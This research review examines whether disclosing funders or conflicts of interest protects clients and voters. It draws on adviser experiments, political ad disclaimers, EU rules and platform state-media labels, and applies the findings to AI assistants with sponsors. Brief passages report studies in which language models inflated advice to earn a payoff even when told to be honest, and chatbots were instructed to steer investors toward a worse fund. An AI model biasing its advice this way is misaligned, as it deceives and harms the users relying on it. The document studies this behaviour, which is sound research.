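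A direct replication of the house-price experiment again found that disclosure made advice more biased, but it found little or no effect on clients' estimates or accuracy. When the researcher pooled the original and the replication, clients did lose money from disclosure. The evidence that advisers exaggerate more is stronger than the evidence about how clients respond. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a version of the coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can worsen the problem and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

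### What could carry over to software

Most of this research involved human advisers, so applying it to AI assistants is largely inference. Moral licensing is unlikely to carry over directly, since it depends on an adviser's guilt. But the people who run an assistant can feel guilt, and a manager who would not secretly bias its answers might be more willing to bias them once a disclosure notice is on the screen.

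Strategic exaggeration does not depend on guilt. If a funder disclosure reduced sales, an operator could keep rewriting the system prompt and measuring the results until sales recovered. An operator with millions of conversations can measure how much users discount the advice, whereas a human adviser has to guess.

Models will bias their advice when their instructions give them a reason to. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) showed eight models a number between 0 and 1 and a payoff rule that rewarded them if the person they advised guessed higher than the truth by a set amount. The models mostly reported the true number plus that amount. Telling them honesty was important made a negligible difference.

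A client who knew the amount could subtract it, but a strategic adviser would then exaggerate more. The study compares the models with a classic economic theory in which the client knows the adviser's bias and precise figures lose credibility for this reason. If the adviser wants the guess to be 0.12 too high, a credible message can convey at most whether the number is below or above 0.26. The client then guesses the middle of the range, either 0.13 or 0.63. An adviser who sees exactly 0.26 wants a guess of 0.38, which is equally far from both, so an adviser who sees a lower or higher number gains nothing by misreporting which range it is in. In this theory, even perfect disclosure of the bias leaves the client with much less information than an unbiased adviser could give. The models revealed far more than the theory predicts. The study did not test whether they would exaggerate more after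 learning that the client had seen a warning.

Pressure to comply is probably weaker with a machine, because users have less reason to worry about insulting it or depriving it of a bonus. Users also often decide alone, which reduced compliance in the die-roll experiments. An operator could restore some of the pressure with a notice such as "purchases you make here keep this service free". A notice from a browser or app store would be less likely to sound like a request.

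Greubel and colleagues ran the closest test with software. It had 3,700 participants, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026). They chose between two index fund providers, one of which was better however the market performed because of its fees. A chatbot raised the share choosing the better provider by 23.6 percentage points when instructed to promote that provider, and lowered it by 29.3 points when instructed to promote the worse one. These effects were about the same when participants learned that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice. Human advisers on commission influenced participants less than the chatbot did.

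Disclosure neither protected these investors nor made them more compliant. The bank's name may have added some authority that offset any suspicion. Because the researchers controlled the chatbot's instructions, the experiment could not show whether a real bank would respond to disclosure by making its chatbot push harder. In the coin-jar experiment, most of the damage came from advisers pushing harder after disclosure.

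A chatbot can also earn more trust than a person without having more influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot, with another person or with nobody. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups.

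The tendency of advisers to avoid conflicts when they must disclose them may carry over best to AI companies, because companies decide whether to accept sponsors. A disclosure rule would influence them most if it applied before they signed sponsorship contracts and if they could earn enough from subscriptions instead. However, the advisers who refused conflicts in the laboratory gave up only a few dollars, while a company might have to give up a large part of its revenue.

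Users could also compare answers from different assistants. Cain and colleagues found that seeing unbiased advice alongside biased advice helped people discount the biased advice properly. Asking a second assistant takes seconds and costs far less than seeing a second doctor, but it helps only if the second assistant does not have the same sponsor.

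## Donor names on political advertisements

US federal law has required political advertisements to name their sponsor since 1971. A group can identify itself accurately without revealing who funds it, so voters often learn much less from a sponsor's name than clients learned in the adviser experiments, where they were told exactly what the adviser stood to gain.

### What the law requires and what it leaves out

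*Advertising and disclaimers*, a guide from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers federal campaign finance law, describes the rules for notices on political advertisements. If a group advertises without a candidate's authorisation, it must give its full name, a way to contact it, and a statement that no candidate authorised the message. On television, the written notice must stay on screen for at least four seconds and fill at least 4% of the picture's height. A representative must also say aloud that the group "is responsible for the content of this advertising". Online, people must be able to see the notice without clicking. If the full notice would fill more than a quarter of an online advertisement, the sponsor can shorten it to its name and a link or icon that leads to the rest in one step.

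A group called USA Forward could follow all of these rules without naming a donor. Many non-profits that spend money on elections, especially those under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, do not have to disclose their donors publicly. Reformers call money from hidden donors "dark money". Super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they stay independent of candidates, must disclose their donors. But they can take money from non-profits that don't disclose theirs, so the Wesleyan Media Project's *Dark money on TV in the 2024 elections* classes many super PACs as only partially disclosing.

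*Money in Politics Roundup* (Petry, 2026) puts dark money spending on federal races at $1.9 billion or more in the 2024 cycle, nearly double the 2020 record. Petry writes for the Brennan Center, which wants stricter disclosure laws, and describes other ways to keep information from voters. A new committee called Kentucky 4th PAC spent $6.5 million in the last weeks of a 2026 congressional primary, and its donor report was not due until after the vote. Super PACs with money from the AI industry ran advertisements about immigration and health care in a New York primary without mentioning AI. Neither the FEC's rules nor the Federal Trade Commission's, which cover only commercial products, apply to payments to influencers for political posts.

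### Naming the donors

*Ads and Editorials* (Lesenyie, 2024) reviews experiments in which the same attack persuaded people more when an unknown group sponsored it than when the rival candidate did. Voters can also punish a candidate for attacking a rival, whereas an unknown group has no reputation to lose. In one experiment, an endorsement from an invented group, Citizens for a Safer America, was as persuasive as one from the National Rifle Association among people who liked the association.

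Dowling and Wichowsky (2013), in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, tested whether information about donors would weaken such attacks. According to Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013), 1,213 participants watched a real advertisement from the 2010 Missouri Senate race, in which the super PAC American Crossroads attacked the Democratic candidate, Robin Carnahan. Some then saw a list of the group's top five donors and the amounts they gave, while others read a news article about the group.

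People who saw the list were more supportive of Carnahan than those who learned nothing about the donors. A news article that named the top donors had no apparent effect. The researchers compare the list to a nutrition label, which people can take in without reading a story, but they say the evidence that format matters is limited. An article reporting that the group kept its donors secret weakened the attack more than the list of names did.

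In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015) showed participants a fictional attack advertisement. They varied whether its sponsor was a candidate or an unknown group, whether the group had small or large donors, and whether participants learned about the donors from news reports or from a disclaimer in the advertisement. Without donor information, the group's advertisement was more effective than the candidate's. Disclosure made the two equally effective. Groups with small donors did no better after disclosure than groups with large donors.

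That last result does not fit well with the usual argument for disclosure, that voters can judge a message better once they know whose interests lie behind it. If participants had judged messages this way, a group with thousands of small donors should probably have kept more of its influence than one with a few rich backers. Participants may instead have reacted to being reminded that somebody was paying. Such a general reaction makes messages less persuasive without helping voters distinguish between sponsors.

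These five researchers later worked together to compare the notices themselves. For *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising* (Dowling, Fowler and colleagues, 2016), they recruited 2,020 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants read about an invented state senate race, rated both candidates, watched a professionally made ad attacking one of them, Mike Erickson, and rated them again. The versions of the ad differed only in the notice at the end.

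| Notice at the end of the attack | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Comparison group |
| Standard notice naming USA Forward | No different from having no notice |
| USA Forward, "which does not disclose the identity of its donors" | Generally ineffective |
| USA Forward, with four top donors and their amounts | More votes for Erickson than with the non-disclosure notice, but no significant difference from having no notice |
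| The rival candidate's own notice | Less damage to Erickson's rating than with no notice |

The attack lowered Erickson's rating by more than one point on a five-point scale regardless of the notice, and only 16% of participants said they would vote for him. Even the best notice reduced the damage only slightly. The advertisement also accused Erickson of serving "special interests", which may have made all participants think about money in politics and so hidden some of the differences between the notices' effects.

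The top donors in this experiment were invented people and companies, such as Ted Clayton ($3 million) and Telanova Technologies ($1.1 million), so participants could not have known what any of them wanted from a state senator. Any effect the list had must have come from the size of the sums or the impression that rich outsiders were interfering, which again suggests a general suspicion of money. Voters might learn more from a list of real donors if they recognized the names, but they could learn nothing if most of the names were unfamiliar.

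### Telling voters that the donors are secret

The Yale law professor Heather Gerken proposed the third notice in the table. It would require a group that lawfully hides its donors to say so in its advertisements. The advantage of this "non-disclosure disclosure" is that regulators could impose it without forcing anyone to reveal a name. Dowling and colleagues suggest that it failed because one clause at the end of an advertisement is too subtle for the average voter. That would explain why it did worse than the news article in the earlier study, which gave secret donors far more attention.

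Voters care about secrecy when someone points it out clearly. In *Voters Use Campaign Finance Transparency and Compliance Information*, Wood (2022) described two candidates in a party primary, Johnson and Conley, to 504 Americans. For most participants, Johnson matched their own ideology and Conley was 20 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. Half the participants also saw grades from a nonpartisan transparency group. Johnson got a C because groups supporting the campaign let their donors stay anonymous, and Conley got an A because Conley and the supporting groups disclosed more than the law required.

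The C lowered Johnson's favourability from about 55 to 46 points, and participants' stated likelihood of voting for Johnson fell by a similar amount, even though Johnson had broken no law and had not asked for the anonymous support. The A raised Conley's scores by a little over 4 points. Participants punished secrecy about twice as much as they rewarded openness, so a company may lose more if it is caught hiding its funders than it would gain from being praised for disclosing them.

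Participants who saw no grades barely distinguished between the candidates' ideologies, so this experiment could not show whether transparency matters when policy is also at stake. In Wood's second, more demanding experiment, 1,490 people chose between candidates in six pairs of profiles, which varied at random in policy positions, fundraising, professional background and other traits. Discouraging support from anonymous donors raised a candidate's chance of selection by 6 percentage points compared with accepting it. Breaking the disclosure rules, for instance by missing filing deadlines, lowered that chance by 12 points, and disclosing more than the law requires raised it by about 2 points.

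These effects stayed fairly stable when participants disagreed with a candidate about immigration or sex education. They also appeared in both parties. Candidates who discouraged anonymous money gained 7 points among Democrats and 5 among Republicans, although Republican leaders have long opposed stricter disclosure laws. Wood also cites research on real elections in which incumbents lost votes after random FEC audits revealed they had broken campaign finance rules.

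Both experiments showed the information directly to people who had little else to judge by, and both concerned primaries, where party labels do not help voters choose. In a general election, the candidate's party is a stronger guide than anything about funding. Still, a letter grade with a one-sentence reason had a clear effect, while Gerken's clause had almost none. Rating a candidate is different from watching an attack, which may explain part of the gap. But voters could also use the grade without interpreting the underlying information themselves, much as diners in Los Angeles use hygiene grades.

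### Vague names

Sponsors can use a group's name to hide their identity even more easily in ballot measure campaigns, because campaigners usually create a new group for each vote. In 2010 the utility company Pacific Gas & Electric supplied $46.4 million of the $46.5 million behind California's Proposition 16, which concerned publicly owned utilities. The group it created was called Californians to Protect Our Right to Vote.

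Lesenyie (2020), in *Reading the Fine Print*, measured how knowledgeable and trustworthy people thought campaign names and the donors behind them were, then varied the notice on six advertisements about ballot measures. A "veiled" notice gave only the campaign's name, and a fuller one named the donor. People tended to reject arguments from donors they did not find credible. Those donors appeared to be more persuasive when the notice showed only the campaign's name.

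The veiled notice was not generally more persuasive than no notice. It made no difference in three of the six cases and reduced support in some others. The main harm is that a sponsor can obey the disclosure rule while avoiding the penalty that its real name would bring. The soft-drink manufacturers in the earlier example could do the same by funding the assistant through a group with a name like Citizens for Healthy Choices. If the law required only the group's name, the notice would often have no effect.

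*Reading the Fine Print?*, Lesenyie's 2016 brief on the same research, reports that people recalled the sponsor equally well whether the notice appeared in the first or last five seconds of an advertisement.

In Britain, too, a vague group name draws more trust than the name of an opposing party. In *Online political adverts*, Stafford, Gordon and colleagues (2024) changed the apparent source of three real Facebook advertisements, on climate change, sex education and shipbuilding. Labour and Conservative supporters saw each one with the logo and name of their own party, the opposing party or an unfamiliar group. In the first experiment, trust was about one point higher on a seven-point scale when the advertisement seemed to come from the participant's own party than from the opposing party, with the unfamiliar group in between. A preregistered repeat with 404 people found the same pattern,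 with smaller differences.

The shipbuilding advertisement came from Keep Britain Afloat, a real group with links to the trade union Unite and, through it, to Labour. Conservative supporters trusted the advertisement about as much under that name as under their own party's, and more than under Labour's. Stafford and colleagues call this "clandestine campaigning". In this experiment, an unknown group was a better messenger than a known opponent, even though one theory holds that people are sceptical of strangers by default.

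### Donors' privacy and other objections

The political economist David Primo argues against mandatory donor disclosure in *What Social Science Tells Us About Forced Donor Disclosure*, written for the Philanthropy Roundtable, a group for charitable donors with an obvious interest in donor privacy. Primo argues first that the information adds little. In Primo's experiment, people who had a voter guide and news articles about a ballot measure were no better at identifying interest groups' positions when the articles also named the donors. In later research by Thomas Robinson, funding information had little separate effect on votes once people also knew things like a candidate's party.

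Lesenyie's later experiment gives this objection some support. In it, 327 students saw advertisements about California ballot measures, some with a notice naming a credible backer. Some students first read an opposing newspaper editorial. The editorial changed opinions in every case, while the backer's name had a small and much less consistent effect. The students were mostly liberal and better informed than the average voter, so the result may not hold for everyone. Still, seeing arguments on both sides is closer to a real campaign than watching a single advertisement alone.

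Donor names can also mislead voters. Primo cites an experiment in which well-informed voters made good use of information about donors, but less informed ones sometimes voted against their own interests because they didn't know what the donors stood for. In another experiment, voters assumed that interest groups they had never heard of shared their views. A pro-redistribution voter who learns that an anti-redistribution group approves of a politician could then trust that politician more when they should trust them less.

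The privacy objection concerns donors more than voters. In the 1950s, Alabama tried to obtain the membership list of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, whose members had good reason to fear reprisals, and the Supreme Court ruled in the association's favour. Today anyone can look up the names, addresses and employers of people who give $200 or more to federal candidates. *Disclosing Disclosure* (Carpenter, Primo and colleagues, 2014) cites a national survey in which 82% of people favoured disclosing contributors' details. When asked about their own details, 56% opposed disclosing their name, address and occupation, and 71% opposed naming their employer.

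Disclosure may lead some donors to give less. In *Political Participation and Civic Courage*, La Raja (2013) used a national survey to ask people about giving to a candidate, varying whether donations of $1, $50 or $100 would require private information. Publicity made people more inclined to give less or nothing, particularly if their politics differed from those of their friends, neighbours or colleagues. Primo also describes a field experiment in which people who learned about their neighbours' donations became less likely to give if they supported the other side.

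Carpenter and colleagues tried to observe the effect in real campaigns. They asked 1,063 congressional candidates to add a line to their donation pages warning donors that their details would appear in searchable online databases. Only 21 agreed, far too few for an experiment. All but one were challengers or candidates for open seats, and only one won. The researchers interpret the refusals as a sign that candidates expect the warning to reduce donations, but the evidence is weak because 985 never replied, and campaigns ignore many requests in the months before an election.

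The privacy objection is strongest against public databases of people who gave a few hundred dollars. It is much weaker against a notice like Massachusetts's, which names the largest donors to an advertisement, because a company that gives $2.7 million to influence an election has less claim to privacy. Most funders of an AI assistant would be companies, investors and advertisers, so they would resemble these large donors.

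### How many people see an online label

All of these findings depend on voters seeing the notice. In *Invisible transparency*, Jost and colleagues used eye tracking with 177 participants to compare two versions of Facebook's disclaimer on political advertisements with one the researchers designed. Most participants did not fixate on the disclaimer, however prominent it was.

In 2018 Facebook added the payer's name to its political advertisements. Binford and colleagues tested the new wording in an eye-tracking experiment with 120 participants. Unlike participants in the study above, theirs looked at the label, but they were no better at identifying who had paid. Differences in the labels and test pages may explain why people looked in only one of the studies. Facebook's label failed at the comprehension stage of the warning chain, while the other label failed at the attention stage. A doctoral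 dissertation by Jansen tested notices that explain why a user is seeing an advertisement, and found that different versions made no difference to whether people recognised the targeting.

British law now requires online political material to carry an imprint, a line of small print giving the name and address of the promoter and of anyone the promoter is acting for. Stafford and colleagues tested imprints on 1,108 Labour and Conservative supporters. Every advertisement carried the logo of an unfamiliar group, and only the imprint showed whether it came from a party, a party-linked organisation or a source they wouldn't recognise.

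Naming the reader's own party in the small-print imprint, rather than the opposing one, made no statistically reliable difference to trust, interest or willingness to click. The same information had mattered a good deal when it was shown with logos and large names. People trusted the advertisement most when the imprint named only the unfamiliar group, and significantly more than when it named the party they opposed. Some participants probably read the imprint, since trust should otherwise have been the same under every version. But the differences were small, and the researchers want more tests before anyone bases policy on them.

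Large platforms also keep ad libraries, which are public databases where anyone can search for political advertisements and see who paid for them. Stafford and colleagues found their three test advertisements in Facebook's library, and a journalist can use one to link an obscure group to a party. Few voters probably consult these libraries, since they help only someone who already suspects an advertisement and has time to investigate. Research on campaign finance records finds that voters know little about what the records contain, and Carpenter and colleagues cite evidence that news reports use them less often than people commonly think. A library of an assistant's sponsors and system prompts would probably also be read mostly by specialists, and its value would depend on whether reporters and researchers brought its contents to users' attention.

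### The European regulation and the platforms' withdrawal

The European Union has gone further than either country. Regulation (EU) 2024/900, on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, has applied in full since 10 October 2025, and researchers have since used it as a model for chatbot notices. The regulation covers advertising by parties and candidates, and paid messages from anyone else if they are both likely and designed to influence a vote or legislation.

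Every such advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as political and names the sponsor and any other organisation that ultimately controls the sponsor. The label must also identify the election, referendum or law that the message concerns, and disclose any use of targeting. It must include or link to a longer notice that gives the amount spent and whether the money came from public or private sources, inside or outside the EU. The regulation also provides for a European database of online political advertisements.

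The requirement to name the controlling organisation could reveal who controls many groups with vague names. Pacific Gas & Electric, for example, would have found it hard to hide behind Californians to Protect Our Right to Vote. But a donor who pays for a campaign without controlling the group that runs it could stay off the label, and voters would learn very little about that donor's interests from "private money from inside the EU".

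Besides requiring labels, the regulation lets advertisers use personal data to target people online only if those people have given explicit consent for political advertising in particular. Advertisers also cannot build profiles from sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions. Sponsors from outside the EU cannot advertise about a vote in the three months before it. Fines can reach 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover.

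Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU before the regulation took effect. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made a similar announcement in July 2025 and ended political, electoral and social issue advertising there that October. Google complained that the regulation defined political advertising too broadly and that reliable data on local elections was lacking, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. TikTok already refused political advertisements everywhere.

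Labels probably had little to do with these decisions, since both companies had labelled political advertisements and kept ad libraries for years. The limits on targeting, the broad definition of political advertising and the size of the fines are more likely reasons. Europeans see few of the new labels on these platforms because the platforms no longer accept the advertisements that would carry them.

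In the laboratory, clients did better when disclosure led advisers to turn down a conflict of interest, because the clients then got honest advice. The platforms' withdrawal from political advertising has no such clear benefit for voters. It shut out openly declared advertisements from parties and charities along with disguised ones, and small or new campaigns lost a cheap way to reach people. Politicians can still post for free, and their supporters can still pay influencers. The regulation's labelling duties also cover paid influencer posts, but those payments are harder for a platform to detect than advertisements it has sold itself. An AI company facing similar duties could likewise have its assistant decline political questions in the countries concerned.

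## State-media labels on social platforms

Many of the donor names in the experiments on political advertisements were invented or obscure, so participants learned little from them. On a state-media label, the funder is a foreign government that most people have heard of and often have an opinion about. The platform also writes the label, so the outlet can't choose flattering words.

Some outlets do little to publicize their links to a government. RT, a Russian state television network, dropped the name Russia Today in 2009. Its subsidiary In the Now looks like any other short-video news service, as Nassetta and Gross (2020) note in *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation*.

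### Labels about money and labels about control

Three large platforms introduced labels between 2018 and 2020, starting with users in the United States or with a few countries' outlets.

| Platform | First labels | Wording for RT | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | February 2018 | "RT is funded in whole or in part by the Russian government" | Box below the video, with a link to Wikipedia |
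| Facebook | June 2020 | "Russia state-controlled media" | Small grey type below the outlet's name |
| Twitter | August 2020 | "Russia state-affiliated media" | Small grey type below the outlet's name, with an icon |

YouTube's label discloses only an outlet's funding, while Facebook's and Twitter's labels concern editorial control. Gleicher (2020), in *Labeling State-Controlled Media On Facebook*, explained that funding "alone doesn't tell the full story", so Facebook would also look at ownership, newsroom leadership and editorial guidelines. An outlet could avoid the label if a law protected its independence, it had procedures to uphold that independence, and a credible outside body had confirmed that both were working. Twitter used a similar test and gave the BBC and NPR, the American public radio network, as examples of state-financed outlets it would not label.

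*Independent by Exception* (Dragomir, 2026) lists 588 state and public media outlets around the world and classes 95 of them as editorially independent. A label based only on funding would not distinguish those 95 from the other 493.

Platforms applied their rules unevenly. *Inconsistencies in State-Controlled Media Labeling* (Buckley, Wack and colleagues, 2020) reported that in October 2020 Instagram labeled the page of CGTN America, a Chinese state broadcaster, but not CGTN Europe's. Facebook did not label the temporary posts called Stories, and TikTok had no labels. Labels were also missing from many Facebook posts in which ordinary users shared an outlet's articles, according to a count by a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in *Facebook failing to label 91% of posts containing Russian propaganda about Ukraine*.

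### The dispute over NPR

In early April 2023, about five months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company labelled NPR "state-affiliated media", the same term it used for RT. It also deleted the sentence in its guidelines that had exempted NPR and the BBC from the label. WHYY's *NPR quits Twitter after being falsely labeled as ‘state-affiliated media’* (2023) reports that NPR had a budget of $300 million a year, and that under 1% of this came from the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which the federal government funds. NPR also earned fees from local stations, which got about 13% of their funds from the corporation and other government sources.

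Musk told an NPR reporter that he had relied on a Wikipedia page about publicly funded broadcasters, and that anyone who thought a government had no influence over what it funds was deluded. NPR's chief executive, John Lansing, replied that all journalism has some source of revenue and that independence is what matters. Twitter changed NPR's label to "government-funded media" and also gave it to the BBC and the American television network PBS. NPR stopped posting on 12 April. Late on 20 April Twitter removed all its labels for media outlets, including those on RT and the Chinese news agency Xinhua, according to Louisville Public Media's *Twitter removes all labels about government ties from NPR and other outlets* (2023). Meta kept its labels and extended them to its new network, Threads, that August.

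The label "government-funded" was arguably true of NPR, which received some government money, but it was misleading because readers couldn't tell whether a broadcaster got 1% or all of its income from a government, or whether the funding gave the government any control. A notice that an AI assistant is "partly funded by" a company would have the same problem. The dispute also showed a weakness in leaving labels to a platform, since a new owner could change the criteria within days and then drop the labels altogether.

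### A label that viewers could hardly miss

Nassetta and Gross tested whether YouTube's label protects people against false claims in RT videos. Their analysis covers 580 Americans in April 2020 and 1,275 in July. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group watched a video about birdwatching. The others watched an RT clip with no label, with YouTube's label below it, or with the same words shown in the video frame for ten seconds before and after the clip.

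In April, YouTube's label was light grey. Only 38% of people shown it reported noticing a label, and the group as a whole was no more likely to know that RT was state-funded than people who saw the clip without one. YouTube had changed the colour to blue by July, when 51% noticed the label and 51% knew about the funding, up from 36% in April. The new colour probably helped, although the July participants were different people watching a different clip. Also in July, 71% of people shown the version inside the frame noticed it and 64% knew who funded RT, so some people noticed the label without absorbing or believing it.

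The July clip accused elite media of inventing stories about Russian interference in the 2020 election. Without a label, it lowered trust in outlets like CNN and NBC by 5% compared with the birdwatching video. With YouTube's label, the drop was smaller and only marginally significant. When the label's words appeared inside the video frame, trust was indistinguishable from the birdwatching group's.

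The pattern favours prominent labels, but the evidence is weak. The effect to prevent was small, and comparing each group with the birdwatching group is less convincing than testing the two labels directly against each other. People who saw YouTube's own label also watched on YouTube, alongside its recommended videos, while the rest watched inside the survey.

As a side effect, participants who saw YouTube's label in July had less trust in news from social media and in outlets they did not often encounter. Such general wariness can also lead people to reject accurate reporting.

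### Twitter's grey tags and belief in false claims

*State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* (Betzer, Booth and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger, preregistered experiment, run in May 2022 with the tags as Twitter then displayed them. The 2,555 American participants read 16 tweets one at a time and rated the accuracy of a claim from each, from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). Six tweets, three true and three false, appeared under the name of the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper that only 12.6% of participants had heard of.

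The researchers randomly varied the labels. Three groups saw a grey tag on the *Global Times* tweets that identified it as state-affiliated media from China, Serbia or an unnamed country. A fourth group saw a larger blue label below each false tweet, stating that fact-checkers had found it false. The last group saw no labels.

| Label | Rated accuracy of the false *Global Times* tweets | Participants who recalled that type of label |
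|---|---|---|
| None | 1.92 | 11.0% wrongly recalled a state-media tag |
| China state-affiliated media | 1.99 | 14.6% |
| Serbia state-affiliated media | 1.98 | 31.3% |
| State-affiliated media | 1.92 | 25.2% |
| Fact-check | 1.73 | 52.1% |

The tags did not reduce belief in the false claims. This null result is fairly precise. The plausible range for the three tags combined is from a drop of 0.03 points to a rise of 0.09. The tags also did not change ratings of the true tweets or trust in the *Global Times*. The fact-check label lowered belief in the false claims by 0.19 points.

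Few people recalled the tags, even though 84% of participants could pick out a tweet they had read. The figure for the China tag is unreliable because the researchers accidentally left the tag off one tweet and put a fact-check label on another. But recall of the other two tags was also low, given that 11% of people who saw no labels falsely remembered a state-media tag.

Because few people noticed the tags, the null result can't rule out a modest effect on those who did. On average, 24% of people in the three tagged groups recalled a tag, or about 13% after subtracting false memories. If the tag affected only that 13%, an overall drop of 0.03 points would mean a drop of roughly 0.2 points among them. The same calculation gives about 0.4 points for the fact-check label, so the state-media tag would probably still have been weaker if everyone had seen it. That is plausible, because a fact-check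 label marks the claim as false, while readers who see a state-media tag have to work out what the funder has to do with the claim.

Earlier experiments had been more encouraging, perhaps because they used more visible labels. Betzer and colleagues point to one by Arnold, Reckendorf and Wintersieck, in which a red alert symbol and text below a tweet reduced belief in false claims.

Some participants may also have taken the tag as a recommendation. Before the experiment, a third of participants reported at least moderate trust in state-affiliated media. In that group, the China and Serbia tags each raised belief in the false tweets by about 0.12 points on a four-point scale. Betzer and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and the result is hard to reconcile with the low recall. If only one person in eight noticed the tag, it would have to have raised belief by about one point among those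 who did. At least part of the result is more likely due to chance.

### Engagement on Facebook and Twitter

Studies of what people do on the platforms have found larger effects. *Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling* (Moravec, Collis and Wolczynski, 2024) reports two randomised experiments on whether people intended to engage with Facebook posts, and a third study comparing actual engagement before and after Facebook introduced its labels. The labels reduced engagement only if users noticed them and had a negative view of the country named. Engagement fell for posts from Russian and Chinese state-controlled pages, but a label naming a well-regarded country such as Canada may have increased it. More people noticed the label after the researchers trained them to.

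As with other labels, the first condition could partly reflect who was paying attention. Facebook also began blocking state-controlled outlets' advertisements to Americans on 17 June 2020, 13 days after it announced the labels, which weakens the before-and-after comparison. The block probably mattered little, since these outlets rarely advertised in the United States. In its announcement, Facebook mentioned no change in how it would rank their posts.

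Liang, Zhu and Li (2023), in *The Effects of Flagging Propaganda Sources on News Sharing*, analysed 49,126 tweets posted by 30 Chinese media accounts before and after Twitter introduced the labels. Sharing fell immediately and stayed lower, particularly for political content. The China Media Project, a research group, found a similar drop when it compared the 50 days before and after the change for 33 accounts. The three largest, belonging to CGTN, Xinhua and the *People's Daily*, each lost more than 20% of their likes and shares per tweet. Likes for the *Global Times* fell by 31%, but iPanda, a state broadcaster's account that posts almost entirely about pandas, gained more than 50%.

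These two studies can't isolate the effect of the label, because Twitter changed the accounts' reach on the same day. It announced that it would stop promoting state-affiliated media in users' timelines, notifications and search results. For example, someone who didn't already follow RT would no longer find its account by searching for its name. Twitter found in a controlled experiment that this filtering cut the reach of Russian state media tweets by 30%, according to NPR's *Twitter once muzzled Russian and Chinese state propaganda. That's over now* (2023). A loss of that size could account for most or all of the drop in engagement with the large Chinese accounts.

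Events on Twitter in 2023 also suggest that reach matters a great deal. In *State-controlled media experience sudden Twitter gains after unannounced platform policy change* (2023), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) examined accounts belonging to RT, CGTN and Iran's PressTV. Several that had been losing followers suddenly began gaining them around 29 March. Former Twitter employees confirmed to NPR that the company had removed the filters. The labels stayed up for another three weeks, so their removal can't have started the rise. However, some accounts kept losing followers, and DFRLab could not find a clear pattern in which ones gained.

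The Hill's *Russia, China, Iran state media see boost on X* reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that engagement with 12 state media accounts rose by 70% in the 90 days after Twitter dropped the labels. Twitter had also ended the filters by then, and they had been in place for most of the earlier period used for comparison.

### Why the experiments and platform data differ

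The loss of reach explains much of the apparent conflict. In the experiment by Betzer and colleagues, all participants saw every tweet and only the label varied. On Twitter, many people who would once have shared a *People's Daily* tweet no longer saw it.

The label probably did not cause the whole drop, because too few users noticed it. If at most about a quarter of users noticed the label, nearly all of them would have had to stop liking and sharing to produce a fall of more than 20%, and even that would not explain the 31% fall for the *Global Times*. Regular followers see the label repeatedly, so more of them may notice it eventually. But Liang and colleagues found that sharing fell immediately, which fits a change in ranking better than readers gradually noticing the label.

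The label may still have had its own effect. The filters applied to whole accounts, yet sharing fell most for political tweets, where readers have more reason to care about a government's involvement. But Twitter's recommendations might have favoured political tweets before the change, in which case losing those recommendations would have reduced sharing of political tweets most.

Sharing is also a different outcome from belief. Someone who thinks a tweet is true may still be embarrassed to pass it on with "China state-affiliated media" under the author's name. Betzer and colleagues asked only about accuracy and trust, so their experiment could not detect that reluctance. Twitter later made sharing harder as well, adding a pop-up in March 2022 that prompted users to find out more before liking or sharing tweets that linked to Chinese state media (China Media Project, 2022).

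An AI company could likewise disclose a sponsor and start recommending the sponsor's products less often at the same time. If users then bought fewer of them, researchers could not tell from sales figures alone whether anyone had read the disclosure.

### Liked and disliked funders

Labels that name a government seem to change behaviour mainly through what people already think of that government. Facebook's labels show this most clearly, with losses for Russia and China and a possible gain for Canada. Betzer and colleagues describe an experiment by Tao and Horiuchi in which tags naming democracies such as Canada and Japan raised perceived accuracy, while tags naming authoritarian countries had no effect on it. Similarly, British party supporters trusted the same message in a political advertisement more under their own party's name than under the opposing party's.

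There is some evidence against the idea that a label's effect depends on people's opinion of the funder. When Betzer and colleagues ran their experiment, about 89% of Americans had a negative view of China, while the most common view of Serbia was neutral. Yet neither country's label affected belief. Betzer, Booth and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Additional results appendix*, that participants' own feelings towards the two countries made no difference. But this is a weak test, because opinions about a funder can't matter to people who haven't noticed its name.

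A label's effect may also depend on what people already know about the outlet. Bradshaw, Elswah and Perini (2023), in *Look Who's Watching*, classified 8,071 comments on videos from five state-funded channels, posted in the days before and after YouTube introduced its label. The share of critical comments rose from 28% to 45% on videos from TRT World, a Turkish channel whose government ties were less widely known. On RT's videos it fell from 20% to 16%, and the odds that a comment criticised RT itself fell by about 70%. RT's videos also got fewer likes per view.

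The researchers suggest that the label put off casual viewers of RT, who might click "like" but seldom comment, while loyal viewers defended the channel. Viewers of TRT World may have learned something new from the label. Both explanations are tentative because the videos from before and after YouTube added the label covered different events, only 438 comments concerned TRT World, and many commenters may have lived outside the United States, the only country where YouTube then showed the label.

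If the effect of naming a funder depends on the funder's reputation, the same disclosure can raise some users' trust and lower others'. "Soft-drink manufacturers help pay for this service" might make one user suspicious and reassure another who likes the brands. The average effect could be close to zero even if both had changed their minds. To detect this, a survey would have to ask people what they thought of the funder before they saw the disclosure.

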